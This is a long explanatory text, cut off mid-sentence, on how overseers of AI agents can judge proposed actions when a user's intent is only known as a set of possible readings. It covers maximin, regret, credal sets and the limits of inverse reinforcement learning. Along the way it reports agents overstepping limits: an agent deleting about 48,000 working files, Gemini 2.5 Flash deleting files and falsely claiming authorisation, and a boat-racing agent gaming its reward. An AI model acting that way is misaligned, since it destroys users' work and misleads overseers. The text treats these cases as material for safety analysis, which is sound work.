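# Choosing safety criteria when the intended behaviour is only known as a set of possibilities

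## What it means to know the intended behaviour only as a set

An AI agent is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or sending messages. An overseer is the person or body that approves or refuses the agent's proposed actions. This job is fairly simple when everyone knows what the agent should achieve, but often nobody does, because the instruction could mean several things and the person who gave it has not said which they meant. Statistics, philosophy and policy analysis have all produced rules for deciding in this situation, and the rules disagree even on small problems.

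Suppose a user tells an agent only to "clean up the old project files". The user may want to free disk space (intention A), to archive the files so that they are out of the way but recoverable (B), or just to see a list of them and decide later (C). The agent can delete the files, archive them or list them. The table gives the value of each action under each intention, using invented numbers where higher is better.

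| Plan | A: free disk space | B: archive the files | C: only list them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 100 | 0 | −40 |
| Archive | 70 | 60 | 5 |
| List | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Delete works extremely well if the user wanted to free up space, but does real damage if they wanted a list. Archive does well under A and B and only just avoids harm under C. List never does badly, though it doesn't achieve much under any of the three. A different plan does best in each column, so no plan is best whatever the user meant.

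A *plan* is anything the overseer could let the agent do, from one command to a complete policy that fixes a response to every situation. A *candidate intention* is one precise reading of what the user wanted, written as a *value* for each plan. The value of plan π under candidate θ is v(π, θ). In the table, for example, v(Delete, C) = −40. The *candidate set* Θ contains every intention the overseer has not ruled out, here {A, B, C}. Relying on that set requires the *coverage assumption*, that the true intention is in it. The table also uses a common scale, so a point means the same in every column. A real overseer would have to justify that scale, because without it nobody could compare a loss of 40 under C with a gain of 10 under A.

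The candidate set depends on context as well as wording. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, call a request underspecified when the request and its context do not together determine the intended sequence of actions. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. "Clean up the old project files" is equally vague every time, but C becomes implausible if the user complained about a full disk a minute earlier. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. Payment was one possible reading, but nothing in the context supported it over the others.

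### Any plan will do, or one intention is right

An instruction can leave several plans open for two reasons. One is that the person giving it does not care which plan the agent picks. People who write software specifications leave such choices open on purpose. Refsdal, Runde and Stølen describe a notation whose "alt" operator lists alternatives and leaves the choice to whoever builds the system. They compare this to a walker making a U-turn, for whom it usually makes no difference whether to turn left or right.

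The clean-up request, by contrast, is open because the user had something definite in mind and the overseer does not know what. *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information* (Couso and Dubois, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of set. A *conjunctive* set describes a real and complete collection, such as all of a person's sisters. A *disjunctive* set describes somebody's incomplete knowledge. If a person has exactly one sister and I can only narrow her down to three women, those three form a disjunctive set. Only one of them is the sister, and the set shrinks as I learn more.

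Both kinds of set occur in the same problem, one inside the other. Suppose the user meant B. A zip file on the office server would satisfy them, and so would a copy on an external drive, so B by itself corresponds to a set of acceptable plans. The overseer therefore has a collection of three such sets, exactly one of which is right. Couso and Dubois call this structure a disjunctive set of conjunctive sets.

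Let Acc(θ) be the set of plans that candidate θ accepts. If the overseer knows which θ is correct, any plan in Acc(θ) is fine. If not, it is a mistake to choose freely from the union of the three sets, because a plan's being accepted by *some* candidate is very weak evidence that the user will be happy with it. A plan in the intersection is accepted by *every* candidate and is much safer, but the intersection may well be empty.

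Agents make this error often. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in a single detail. One task in each pair was fully specified, and the other contained a reason not to go ahead. A model earned credit for a pair only if it acted on the first task and refused or asked for clarification on the second. When the reason was an ambiguous action, models got between 19% (GPT-4o) and 53% (GLM-5) of pairs right, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 50% and GPT-5.5 at 33%. An agent that always acts would score zero, and one that acts at random could not expect more than 25%. Accuracy was on average 37 points higher on the tasks that called for action than on those that called for restraint, so the models mostly failed by going ahead. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each pair once, so the results are weak evidence for how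 individual models rank but much stronger evidence for the direction of the error.

The −40 in the table, for Delete under intention C, also has a counterpart in a test case from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents. A user asked which old files looked unused and which of those would free the most space. Although the request was not vague, the model under test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the files, then called a deletion tool and claimed that the user had authorised it.

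### A set, a distribution, and a set of distributions

So far the overseer has only a list of three candidates. An overseer who knows more can also say how probable each one is. If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the overseer can combine Delete's three values into one expected value: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−40) = 42.

The overseer may also be somewhere in between, fairly sure that A has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 but with no idea how the remainder is split between B and C. The set of all distributions that fit this description is a *credal set*, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Delete's expected value then ranges from 16, when A has probability 0.4 and C has 0.6, to 60, when A has 0.6 and B has 0.4.

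A credal set preserves the difference between having evidence that the odds are even and having no evidence, which a single distribution loses. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of two coins. Someone has watched one land a hundred times, about half of them heads, and knows nothing about the other. A single distribution assigns heads a probability of one half for both coins. A credal set gives {0.5} for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second.

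This can affect choices. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. No single distribution allows both, but a credal set that fixes red at one third and lets blue range from zero to two thirds is compatible with both. The argument is not decisive, because some experiments find the pattern less common than its reputation suggests, and people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

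Laplace proposed giving every candidate the same probability, which would avoid credal sets, but Couso and Dubois object that the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. With three candidates at probability one third each, Delete has an expected value of 20. If we split A into "free as much space as possible" and "free enough to stop the warnings", and both keep A's values, there are four candidates at one quarter each. Delete's expected value then doubles to 40, although the overseer has learned nothing about the user.

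A bare set can be treated as the largest credal set, which contains every distribution over the candidates. Delete's expected value then ranges from −40, when all the weight is on C, to 100, when all the weight is on A. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged, so the lowest expected value is the lowest entry in the row. Someone who cares only about the worst case can therefore use either description and get the same result.

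Suppose B has been ruled out, and the overseer finds a "disk almost full" warning that is four times as likely if the user meant A as if the user meant C. By Bayes' rule, the warning changes the probability of A from p to 4p / (1 + 3p).

- A single prior of 0.5 rises to 0.8.
- A credal set in which p runs from 0.2 to 0.8 moves to the range from 0.5 to about 0.94.
- The full range from 0 to 1 stays exactly where it was, because 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the values between them still fill the whole interval.

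The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *belief inertia*. An overseer who takes the bare set to mean complete ignorance of the probabilities can learn only from evidence that eliminates a candidate. Any honest basis for even loose bounds on the probabilities seems to me a good reason to use them.

The broadest of these terms is *deep uncertainty*. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. The clean-up request meets the last two conditions if the overseer has no probabilities to offer.

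"Cannot agree" could also describe two colleagues who share the folder, one wanting space and the other an archive. A and B are then both real wishes, neither is the right answer, and no amount of further information will rule one out. Levi thought sets of distributions could represent a divided group as well as one undecided person, and much of the mathematics carries over. But a plan that does tolerably under both A and B is then a compromise between people, whereas with one user it is a hedge against misreading what that user wants. The cases that follow have one user and one true intention.

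### What is wanted and what a plan will cause

An overseer can know exactly what the user wants and still approve a disastrous action. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) describes a developer who asked the coding agent Claude Code to copy some files, apply fixes to the copies, test them, and leave the working files alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were actually pointers to the working files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed these pointers without recognising them and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. About 7,300 of those were meant to be deleted, while 48,218 belonged to the working environment. The agent misjudged what its command would do, even though the developer's intention was clear.

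The same table can hold both kinds of doubt. Let m stand for a *world model*, a description of what each plan causes, and write the value as v(π, θ, m). If the old project folder may or may not contain such pointers, each of the three columns splits in two, making six. A rule that uses only the numbers in each row works as before, whatever the columns represent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) treats the two kinds of doubt alike in its proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. It allows both the world model and the *safety specification*, the description of which effects are acceptable, to be a single item, a set or a distribution. Because people are hard to predict, it suggests that a world model could list a set of possible behaviours for each person, with the guarantee checked against every one.

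Decision theory also treats the two sorts of doubt alike. Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* describes a graduate considering medical school who may be unable to put a number on either her chances of succeeding there or how much she would like being a doctor. Weirich allows both numbers to be imprecise.

The overseer can learn about pointers by looking inside the folder, but has to ask the user about intentions. The user may not be able to answer, because on Weirich's account a utility that is imprecise for lack of experience can stay imprecise however long the person reflects. A user who has never needed an old project file again may not know whether they want an archive or an empty disk. The candidate set then describes the user's state of mind as well as the overseer's.

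### Choosing a plan and certifying one

Four names recur in the history of rules for turning rows of numbers into a decision. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions around the worst-case rule, which judges a plan by its lowest value. In 1951 Leonard Savage shifted attention to regret, the gap between what a plan delivers and the best any available plan could have delivered, and so to the minimax regret rule. In 1974 Levi proposed keeping every option that is best in expectation under at least one distribution in the credal set. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed a general theory of such sets, along with a more lenient test that discards an option only if a single rival beats it under every distribution.

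An overseer may only have to approve or reject the plan an agent proposes, rather than choose between plans. Suppose the standard is a *floor*, a minimum value that a plan must reach under every candidate intention. With a floor of 5, Archive and List pass, while Delete fails under B and C. With a floor of 10, only List passes. With any higher floor, the overseer has to refuse all three plans. This can't happen when the overseer chooses between plans, because at least one is always best or tied for best, however poor they all are.

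Certifying is also less sensitive to which other plans are available. If Delete is removed, Archive becomes the best plan under A, even though Archive itself hasn't changed. Whether Archive meets a floor of 5 depends only on the values in its own row.

Dalrymple and colleagues also distinguish a safety specification from a reward function, the score that a learning system tries to maximise. A specification may include a bounded reward, but it must be possible, at least in principle, to satisfy it completely, so that the system then has no incentive to keep optimising. For example, an agent that has to free 20 gigabytes of disk space can stop once it has done so, while one that maximises free space has a reason to keep deleting files. In their scheme, a verifier checks the system against the specification and the world model and issues a certificate, which may be a proof or something weaker,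 such as a bound on the probability of failure.

Certifying requires somebody to defend the standard. Nothing in the table favours a floor of 5 over a floor of 10, yet the choice decides whether the agent may archive anything. Actions that pass can also differ widely in value. With the floor at 5, the agent may submit either Archive or List, and a user who wanted disk space gets 70 from Archive and 10 from List.

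## How the set of candidate intentions is built, and when it is too large

In the clean-up example, somebody had already written down the three intentions. A real overseer has to work them out from what people say, what they do, or what a model has learned about their preferences. Most research on this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, or *state*. Here a reward function is a candidate intention, a policy is a plan, and a plan's value is the average total reward it collects. Researchers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1.

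### Where the candidates come from

The simplest method is to ask people for limits. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), use a set of reward functions whose limits may come from a user or domain expert, from answers to questions, or from observed behaviour. Suppose a colleague who knows the project folder says deleting is worth between −40 and 100, archiving between 5 and 70, and listing between 10 and 20. All three columns of the table fit these ranges, but so do combinations that nobody has in mind, such as deleting worth 100 and archiving worth 5.

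The extra combinations don't matter to an overseer who looks only at Archive's lowest value, which is still 5. But Archive's largest regret, the gap between the best plan's value and its own, rises from 30 to 95, because separate ranges limit each plan's value but allow any combination of values. If the colleague can add that archiving is worth more than 50 whenever deleting is worth more than 50, Archive's largest regret falls to about 50.

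Another method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Suppose the user dealt with the last project personally, had the same three options, and archived the files. If the user chose the best option according to their own reward function, that function could be any that scores Archive at least as high as Delete and List. These reward functions make up the *feasible set*. Of the three columns in the table, only B is in it. But the set also contains a reward function that gives every plan zero, and one that deducts a million points for deleting.

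Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give the general form. If an expert behaves optimally and visits every state, the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + A(s, a),

where s′ is the next state, V can be any number in each state, and A is zero for the action the expert took and zero or negative for every other action. The observations therefore fix only where A must be zero. They leave open how much worse the other actions are, and they don't constrain rewards at all in states the expert never reached.

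People also make mistakes, so it may be unwise to assume that anyone behaves optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε on how far they fall short of the best policy. The candidate set contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator's ε is below α/n, where α is the share of time they spend on state–action pairs nobody had tried and n is the number of pairs already seen. With α = 0.2 and n = 40, ε has to be below 0.005, on a scale where the rewards for all pairs add up to 1. However, a reward function that gives every action the same reward stays in the set no matter how many demonstrators are added, because no action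 is a mistake under it.

Developers of language models often start from a learned reward instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* trained on their choices then scores new responses, with the score serving as a *proxy* for what people want. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) aim to limit regret during training. They start from a credal set of distributions over reward functions and prove that only the mean reward of each distribution affects a policy's value. For each prompt, the credal set then reduces to a ball containing every reward function within a distance δ of the proxy.

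The comparisons determine the centre of this ball, but somebody has to choose the radius. Suppose the proxy equals column A, and we measure distance by adding up the differences between entries. Then B is 110 away and C is 215 away. A radius large enough to include C also includes a reward function under which deleting is worth −115. A small radius may be no safer, because learned rewards can be very wrong in a few places. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. They considered assuming that the true and observed rewards differ by at most a small ε, but rejected this assumption because all their examples violate it.

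A weaker requirement is that the proxy be right on average over familiar situations. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some *reference policy* visits. A learned reward that generalises well to data like its training data should meet this condition for the policy that produced those data. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), Liu, Sun and Zheng take all rewards with a given correlation to the proxy as their candidate set, and train a policy against the worst of them.

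The clean-up example shows the weakness of this set. Suppose earlier agents archived half the time, listed half the time and never deleted anything. Archive scores higher than List under both A and B, so A and B have a correlation of exactly 1 over these two plans, but they disagree by 100 points about Delete. As Liu and colleagues point out, the correlation does not constrain rewards for actions the reference policy never takes, so the worst reward in the set can be arbitrarily low for those actions. An overseer can therefore get a useful guarantee only for plans that keep to actions the reference policy takes.

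### Which ambiguities matter

Even with unlimited data, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the reward function *partially identifiable* in this case. If all the remaining reward functions lead to the same decision, the decision *tolerates* the ambiguity, and the overseer doesn't need to resolve it.

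Three kinds of change leave the ranking of policies exactly as it was:

- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel, apart from −Φ at the starting state, so every policy's total shifts equally.
- **Redistribution** changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same.

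Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

How much of the ranking we can learn depends on how people choose. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, a person takes every action sometimes, and how much more often they take the better of two actions depends on how much better it is. If the model is correct and we know how noisy the person is, their behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank every plan. A person who always behaves optimally reveals less, because we see which actions are best but usually can't rank the others. For example, if someone usually archives files, sometimes lists them and almost never deletes them, we can infer that they prefer listing to deleting, which we couldn't infer if they archived every time.

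Knowing how the plans rank is enough to choose the best one, but not to certify that it meets a floor. Shaping can shift every plan's value by the same amount without visibly changing behaviour. The same observations therefore fit Archive being worth 5 or −500, and the overseer needs a source other than behaviour for the zero point. Regret is a difference between two values, so shaping doesn't affect it, but scaling does. The scale of a person's rewards is hard to separate from their noisiness, since someone who chooses erratically may just not care very much.

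Scaling also makes plain distance a poor way to compare reward functions. Doubling every reward can move a function far from the original without changing which plans are best. A function with tiny rewards can also be very close to its own negative, which ranks plans in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate propose removing the three harmless changes before measuring distance. A small distance then guarantees a small regret relative to the range of possible values, and a large distance means that a large regret is possible.

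An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be serious in another. Suppose a deletion tool sends files to a recycle bin half the time and destroys them the other half. One reward function gives 10 points for either outcome. Another gives 1,000 points for the bin and −980 for destruction, which also averages 10. No behaviour with this tool can distinguish them. But on a server where files reach the bin only 40% of the time, the first still gives 10 while the second averages −188. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in what actions cause, however small, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart as their measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next. This matters because developers often collect data in one setting and deploy the agent in another.

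### When any reward is possible

So far the overseer has assumed some connection between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. So if we assume nothing about the planner, even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

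This severely affects guarantees. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved for agents whose reward signal may be corrupt in any way. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent acts for t steps.

1. Take any reward function R and form its mirror image, 1 − R. If every reward function is possible, the mirror image is possible too. The agent's evidence fits both equally well, so it behaves in the same way whichever is true.
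2. If a policy collects a total of G under R, it collects t − G under the mirror image.
3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect under R. The policy's regret under R is M − G. The best possible total under the mirror image is t − m, so the regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
4. These two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is. At least one of them is therefore (M − m)/2 or more.
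5. Now choose the R for which M − m is largest. That gap is the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function, and every policy risks at least half of it.

We can check this with column A, where Delete, Archive and List are worth 100, 70 and 10. On a scale from 0 to 100, their values in the mirror image are 0, 30 and 90. The regrets in column A and its mirror image are 0 and 90 for Delete, 30 and 60 for Archive, and 90 and 0 for List. Each pair adds up to 90, so every plan's larger regret is at least 45.

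Half is only a lower bound. If each of the three plans can have any value from 0 to 100, an agent minimises its worst-case regret by picking one uniformly at random, and that regret is still about 67. In Wang and colleagues' ball of rewards, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret likewise approaches a uniform choice among all possible responses as δ grows. Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem for regret as a proportion of the attainable value. Its simplest illustration has two states, either of which might be the only one that matters. An agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

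Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of a person's behaviour doesn't identify what the person wants. One very simple explanation is that the person has no preferences and just follows a fixed routine. Another is that they want exactly what they do at every moment. For any sensible account of someone's preferences and biases, there is also an account of about the same complexity in which they want the opposite and are systematically bad at getting it. The argument relies on a reasonable choice of language for measuring complexity, and "reasonable" has no settled definition. But it seems hard to dispute the conclusion that we need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about how people's choices relate to their interests that observation alone can't supply.

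Even modest assumptions can break the symmetry in the proof. The mirror image of A is not among the three intentions in our table, and Archive's largest regret there is 30, a third of List's 90. Everitt and colleagues suggest assuming that the observed reward is correct in certain safe states, such as when a robot is in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. How much this helps depends on the number of safe states and the size of q. With no safe states and no effective limit on q, the symmetry remains. They also show that agents that reason about corruption in the standard Bayesian way can still suffer nearly the largest possible regret under such assumptions.

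### When rewards have no limits

The half-regret theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the expert is assumed to be optimal, a feasible set has no such limits, because any reward function that explains the expert's behaviour still explains it when multiplied by a thousand. This is harmless as long as the agent can copy the expert in the same environment, since the expert's policy has zero regret under every feasible reward there. Lazzati and Metelli consider the case where the agent has to act in a new environment, in which the same actions lead to different states.

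In their example, the starting state has three actions, and the expert takes the first. One feasible reward function gives 0 for every action in the starting state and k for every action elsewhere. In the old environment, this function makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with the expert's choice. In the new environment, an agent that copies the expert's action gets no reward, while a different action leads to a reward of k on every later step. The agent's regret is therefore γk/(1 − γ), or 9,000 if γ is 0.9 and k is 1,000.

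Choosing a different action doesn't help. Another feasible reward function gives a reward of k for the expert's action, and an agent that never takes that action has a regret of k/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 with the same numbers. An agent that chooses at random has part of this regret. Since k can be as large as we like, the worst-case regret is infinite for every policy, so minimising it can't help us choose between them. This case is constructed, but the same thing will happen wherever every policy has some regret under at least one feasible reward, since multiplying the reward multiplies the regret.

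The usual remedy is to keep only rewards between −1 and 1. This makes the worst case finite, but Lazzati and Metelli show that the choice of limits can favour some policies over others. In one example there are two states with two actions in each, which gives four deterministic policies. If we draw rewards uniformly from the permitted range and γ is close to 1, one of these policies is optimal only a sixth of the time, when an equal share would be a quarter. Laplace's rule had a similar problem in the clean-up example, where splitting an intention in two changed the answer.

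Their alternative is to limit the value of the best policy from each state, and how much worse each other action is, rather than the rewards themselves. With suitable limits, every deterministic policy is optimal under an equal share of the set. They then choose the policy with the smallest average regret, rather than guarding against the worst case. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, they only need to plan for a single reward function, the set's average or *centroid*. For the table, the centroid of the three columns gives Delete 20, Archive 45 and List about 13, so we would choose Archive.

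For an optimal expert, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in each state the expert visited. In the remaining states, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives all actions the same reward. An agent that plans with this reward will try to repeat the expert's actions wherever it can. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10-by-10 grid, in a new environment where the controls were reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right. The result was close to the policy that best matched how often the expert had taken each action in each state.

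The centroid avoids the infinite regrets, but it does not bound the regret for any particular reward in the set. The equal shares hold in the environment where the expert acted, but they also may not hold where the agent will act. An overseer who needs protection against the worst candidate still has to justify a limit on how bad things could be.

### When the true intention is missing

All of this pushes the overseer towards a smaller set. Removing C from the table raises Archive's lowest value from 5 to 60, but Archive is still worth only 5 if the user wanted just a list. The user might also have an intention that nobody thought of. For example, if a court may need the files, moving them would be a serious mistake and Archive would be worth −200. The overseer could not learn this from the three columns.

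The published guarantees have the same weakness, which is stated openly in the papers. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy, provided that the true reward is in their correlated set and the policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits on their demonstrators' errors don't rule out any of the rewards they want to recover. If someone overstates how good a demonstrator is, the true reward may be excluded. More data can't restore it, because each new demonstrator can only remove candidates, so a shrinking set may look like progress even after the true reward is gone.

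An overseer can't check the coverage assumption using the candidate set alone, because every worst case, regret and average is computed only over the candidates in it. An empty set is a partial exception, since if no reward function satisfies all the constraints, at least one constraint must be wrong. But a non-empty set doesn't show that the constraints are right, and a good fit to the data is only weak evidence that they are. Skalse and Abate point out that *any* policy which takes every action with some positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can therefore fit such behaviour perfectly, even if the person chose in a completely different way. They also find that slightly wrong assumptions about the discount factor or the effects of actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

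Evidence about coverage has to come from somewhere else. An overseer can ask the user, which has drawbacks, or compare the proxy with a better measure in a few cases. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a stronger "gold" reward model for this purpose. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If the gold model is close to what people want, a comparison like this shows roughly how large δ would have to be and how far a policy can move before the proxy stops being useful.

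The overseer can also test the procedure that produces the sets. Suppose it has built candidate sets for 100 earlier requests, and the users later explained what they had meant. If every set contained the meaning its user gave, the procedure's true failure rate is probably below about 3%. This evidence is useful if new requests resemble the old ones. It is much less useful for an unusual request, or for a plan so harmful that a 3% chance of being wrong is too high.

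Adding a candidate for "something else" as a precaution is useful only with some further assumption about what the plans could be worth. If that candidate allows every plan to be worth anything from −200 to 100, every plan has a worst value of −200 and a largest regret of 300, and neither number helps the overseer choose. The overseer could assume, for example, that listing files changes nothing and so can't be worth less than zero, whatever the user meant. List's worst value is then 0, while Delete and Archive stay at −200. That assumption is easier to defend than a complete list of intentions, but it could still be wrong if, say, the file names are confidential and the agent posts the list in a shared channel.

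## Worst-case guarantees and what they cost

The simplest way to choose from a candidate set is to compare plans by their lowest values. This is the worst-case rule, or *maximin*. It picks the plan π that achieves

max over π of [ min over θ in Θ of v(π, θ) ].

In the file example the lowest values are −40 for Delete, 5 for Archive and 10 for List, so maximin picks List.

*Γ-maximin* is the version for an overseer who has a credal set, written Γ. It compares plans by their lowest expected values:

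max over π of [ min over P in Γ of Σ P(θ) v(π, θ) ].

If Γ contains every distribution over the candidates, the two rules give the same answer.

Choosing List guarantees a value of 10, while Archive guarantees only 5. But List gives up much more than those 5 points if the user meant A or B. Under A, the user gets 10 instead of Archive's 70, a loss of 60, and under B the loss is 50. List does better than Archive only under C, by 15.

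### When the guarantee is worth having

A maximin guarantee holds whichever candidate is true, and the overseer doesn't need a prior to work it out. Splitting A into two versions doubled Delete's expected value under Laplace's rule, but splitting a candidate has no effect on maximin, because two identical columns have the same minimum as one.

The overseer doesn't need precise values either, because maximin depends only on the order of the numbers in the table. Delete could be worth 1,000 under A and −4,000 under C, and the rule would still pick List. Somebody has to judge that 5 under C is worse than 10 under A, but they don't have to judge how much worse.

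The case for a worst-case guarantee is stronger when harm is irreversible. Judging by the average makes most sense when an overseer makes many similar decisions, because gains on some requests make up for losses on others. If Delete destroys the only copy of a user's work, that user may never see the compensating gains. A large enough loss can also end the series of decisions before later gains can offset it.

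The rule also suits situations in which somebody is trying to cause harm. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that Γ-maximin is the best strategy in a game against nature, where nature picks the distribution that hurts the decision-maker most. Nature does not actually try to cause harm, but an attacker may. An attacker who knows how an agent usually reads vague instructions can word a request so that the usual reading is harmful, and statistics about ordinary users are then a poor guide. Heavy optimisation can have a similar effect without malice. The boat-racing agent found the behaviour for which its reward was most misleading, because that behaviour scored best.

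The overseer may do better against an adversary by randomising. Suppose the agent archives the files with probability 2/13 and lists them otherwise. The expected value is then about 19.2 under A and 17.7 under both B and C. No other mixture of the three plans has a higher minimum, and List alone guarantees only 10. Randomising helps only if the adversary must act before seeing which plan the agent drew. It also doesn't help a user who wanted a list and finds the files archived.

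### Axioms for Γ-maximin

We can defend a rule by finding a set of simple principles that imply it, as well as by pointing to its results. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives such a set for Γ-maximin.

In another of Ellsberg's problems, urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B contains 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on urn A, whichever colour they bet on. As with the three-coloured urn, no single distribution fits this preference, but a set of distributions does if the person judges each bet by its lowest expected value across the set.

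Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern plans and *mixtures* of plans. A mixture is a lottery that carries out one plan with a known probability and another plan otherwise.

- **Weak order:** the person can compare any two plans, and the comparisons are consistent, so if f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
- **Continuity:** if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
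- **Monotonicity:** a plan that is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall.
- **Certainty-independence:** the ranking of two plans stays the same if we mix both, in the same proportion, with a plan that has the same value in every state.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two plans are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the person is not indifferent between all plans.

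The first five axioms hold exactly when the person ranks plans by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. The sixth axiom makes that set unique.

The uncertainty aversion axiom expresses the dislike of ambiguity. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B. Their chance of winning is exactly one half, however many black balls the urn contains. The coin toss is a hedge, and the axiom allows the person to prefer it to either bet. If we reversed the axiom, so that mixtures were never better than their parts, the person would rank plans by their *highest* expected value.

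Certainty-independence allows this hedging. Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger axiom, under which mixing with *any* third plan must preserve the ranking, so the coin toss would have to be exactly as good as each bet. Certainty-independence doesn't imply this because it only covers mixing with plans that have the same value in every state, and such plans can't hedge against anything.

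The theorem shows an overseer that Γ-maximin is a coherent way to choose, and that people who violate expected utility in Ellsberg's problems needn't be confused. But it doesn't determine how large the set of distributions should be. A set with one distribution satisfies all the axioms, so ordinary averaging is a special case. Plain maximin needs further assumptions. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) derives it by adding symmetry between the states and a condition called independence of irrelevant information. Symmetry is a strong assumption in the file example, because it treats C the same as A, however odd C may be.

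Disliking ambiguity is also not a reason to prefer maximin to minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) lists an ambiguity aversion axiom of the same kind among those that characterise minimax regret, and notes that maximin satisfies it too.

### Training against every reward correlated with a proxy

Applying maximin to a small table takes a few comparisons, but training a policy against an infinite set of reward functions is much harder. Liu and colleagues found a way to do this for the set they study, which contains rewards correlated with a proxy.

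They first rescale the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. They also fix the mean and standard deviation of the true reward, which we can again take to be 0 and 1 because the choice doesn't affect which policy is best. The candidate set then contains every such reward function R whose correlation with the proxy under the reference policy equals a chosen number r.

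The average reward of a new policy π depends on what π does, while the limits on R depend on what the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues deal with this mismatch in three steps:

1. For each action in each state, let L be how often π takes it, divided by how often the reference policy takes it. The average of R under π equals the average of L × R under the reference policy, so the objective and the limits now refer to the same behaviour.
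2. Give each of the three limits on R (average, spread and correlation) a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price for breaking that limit. With the prices fixed, calculus gives a formula for the worst reward. Apart from an adjustment for the proxy, it is lowest where π acts much more often than the reference policy.
3. Solve for the prices and substitute them back. The search for the worst reward disappears, and the policy only has to maximise

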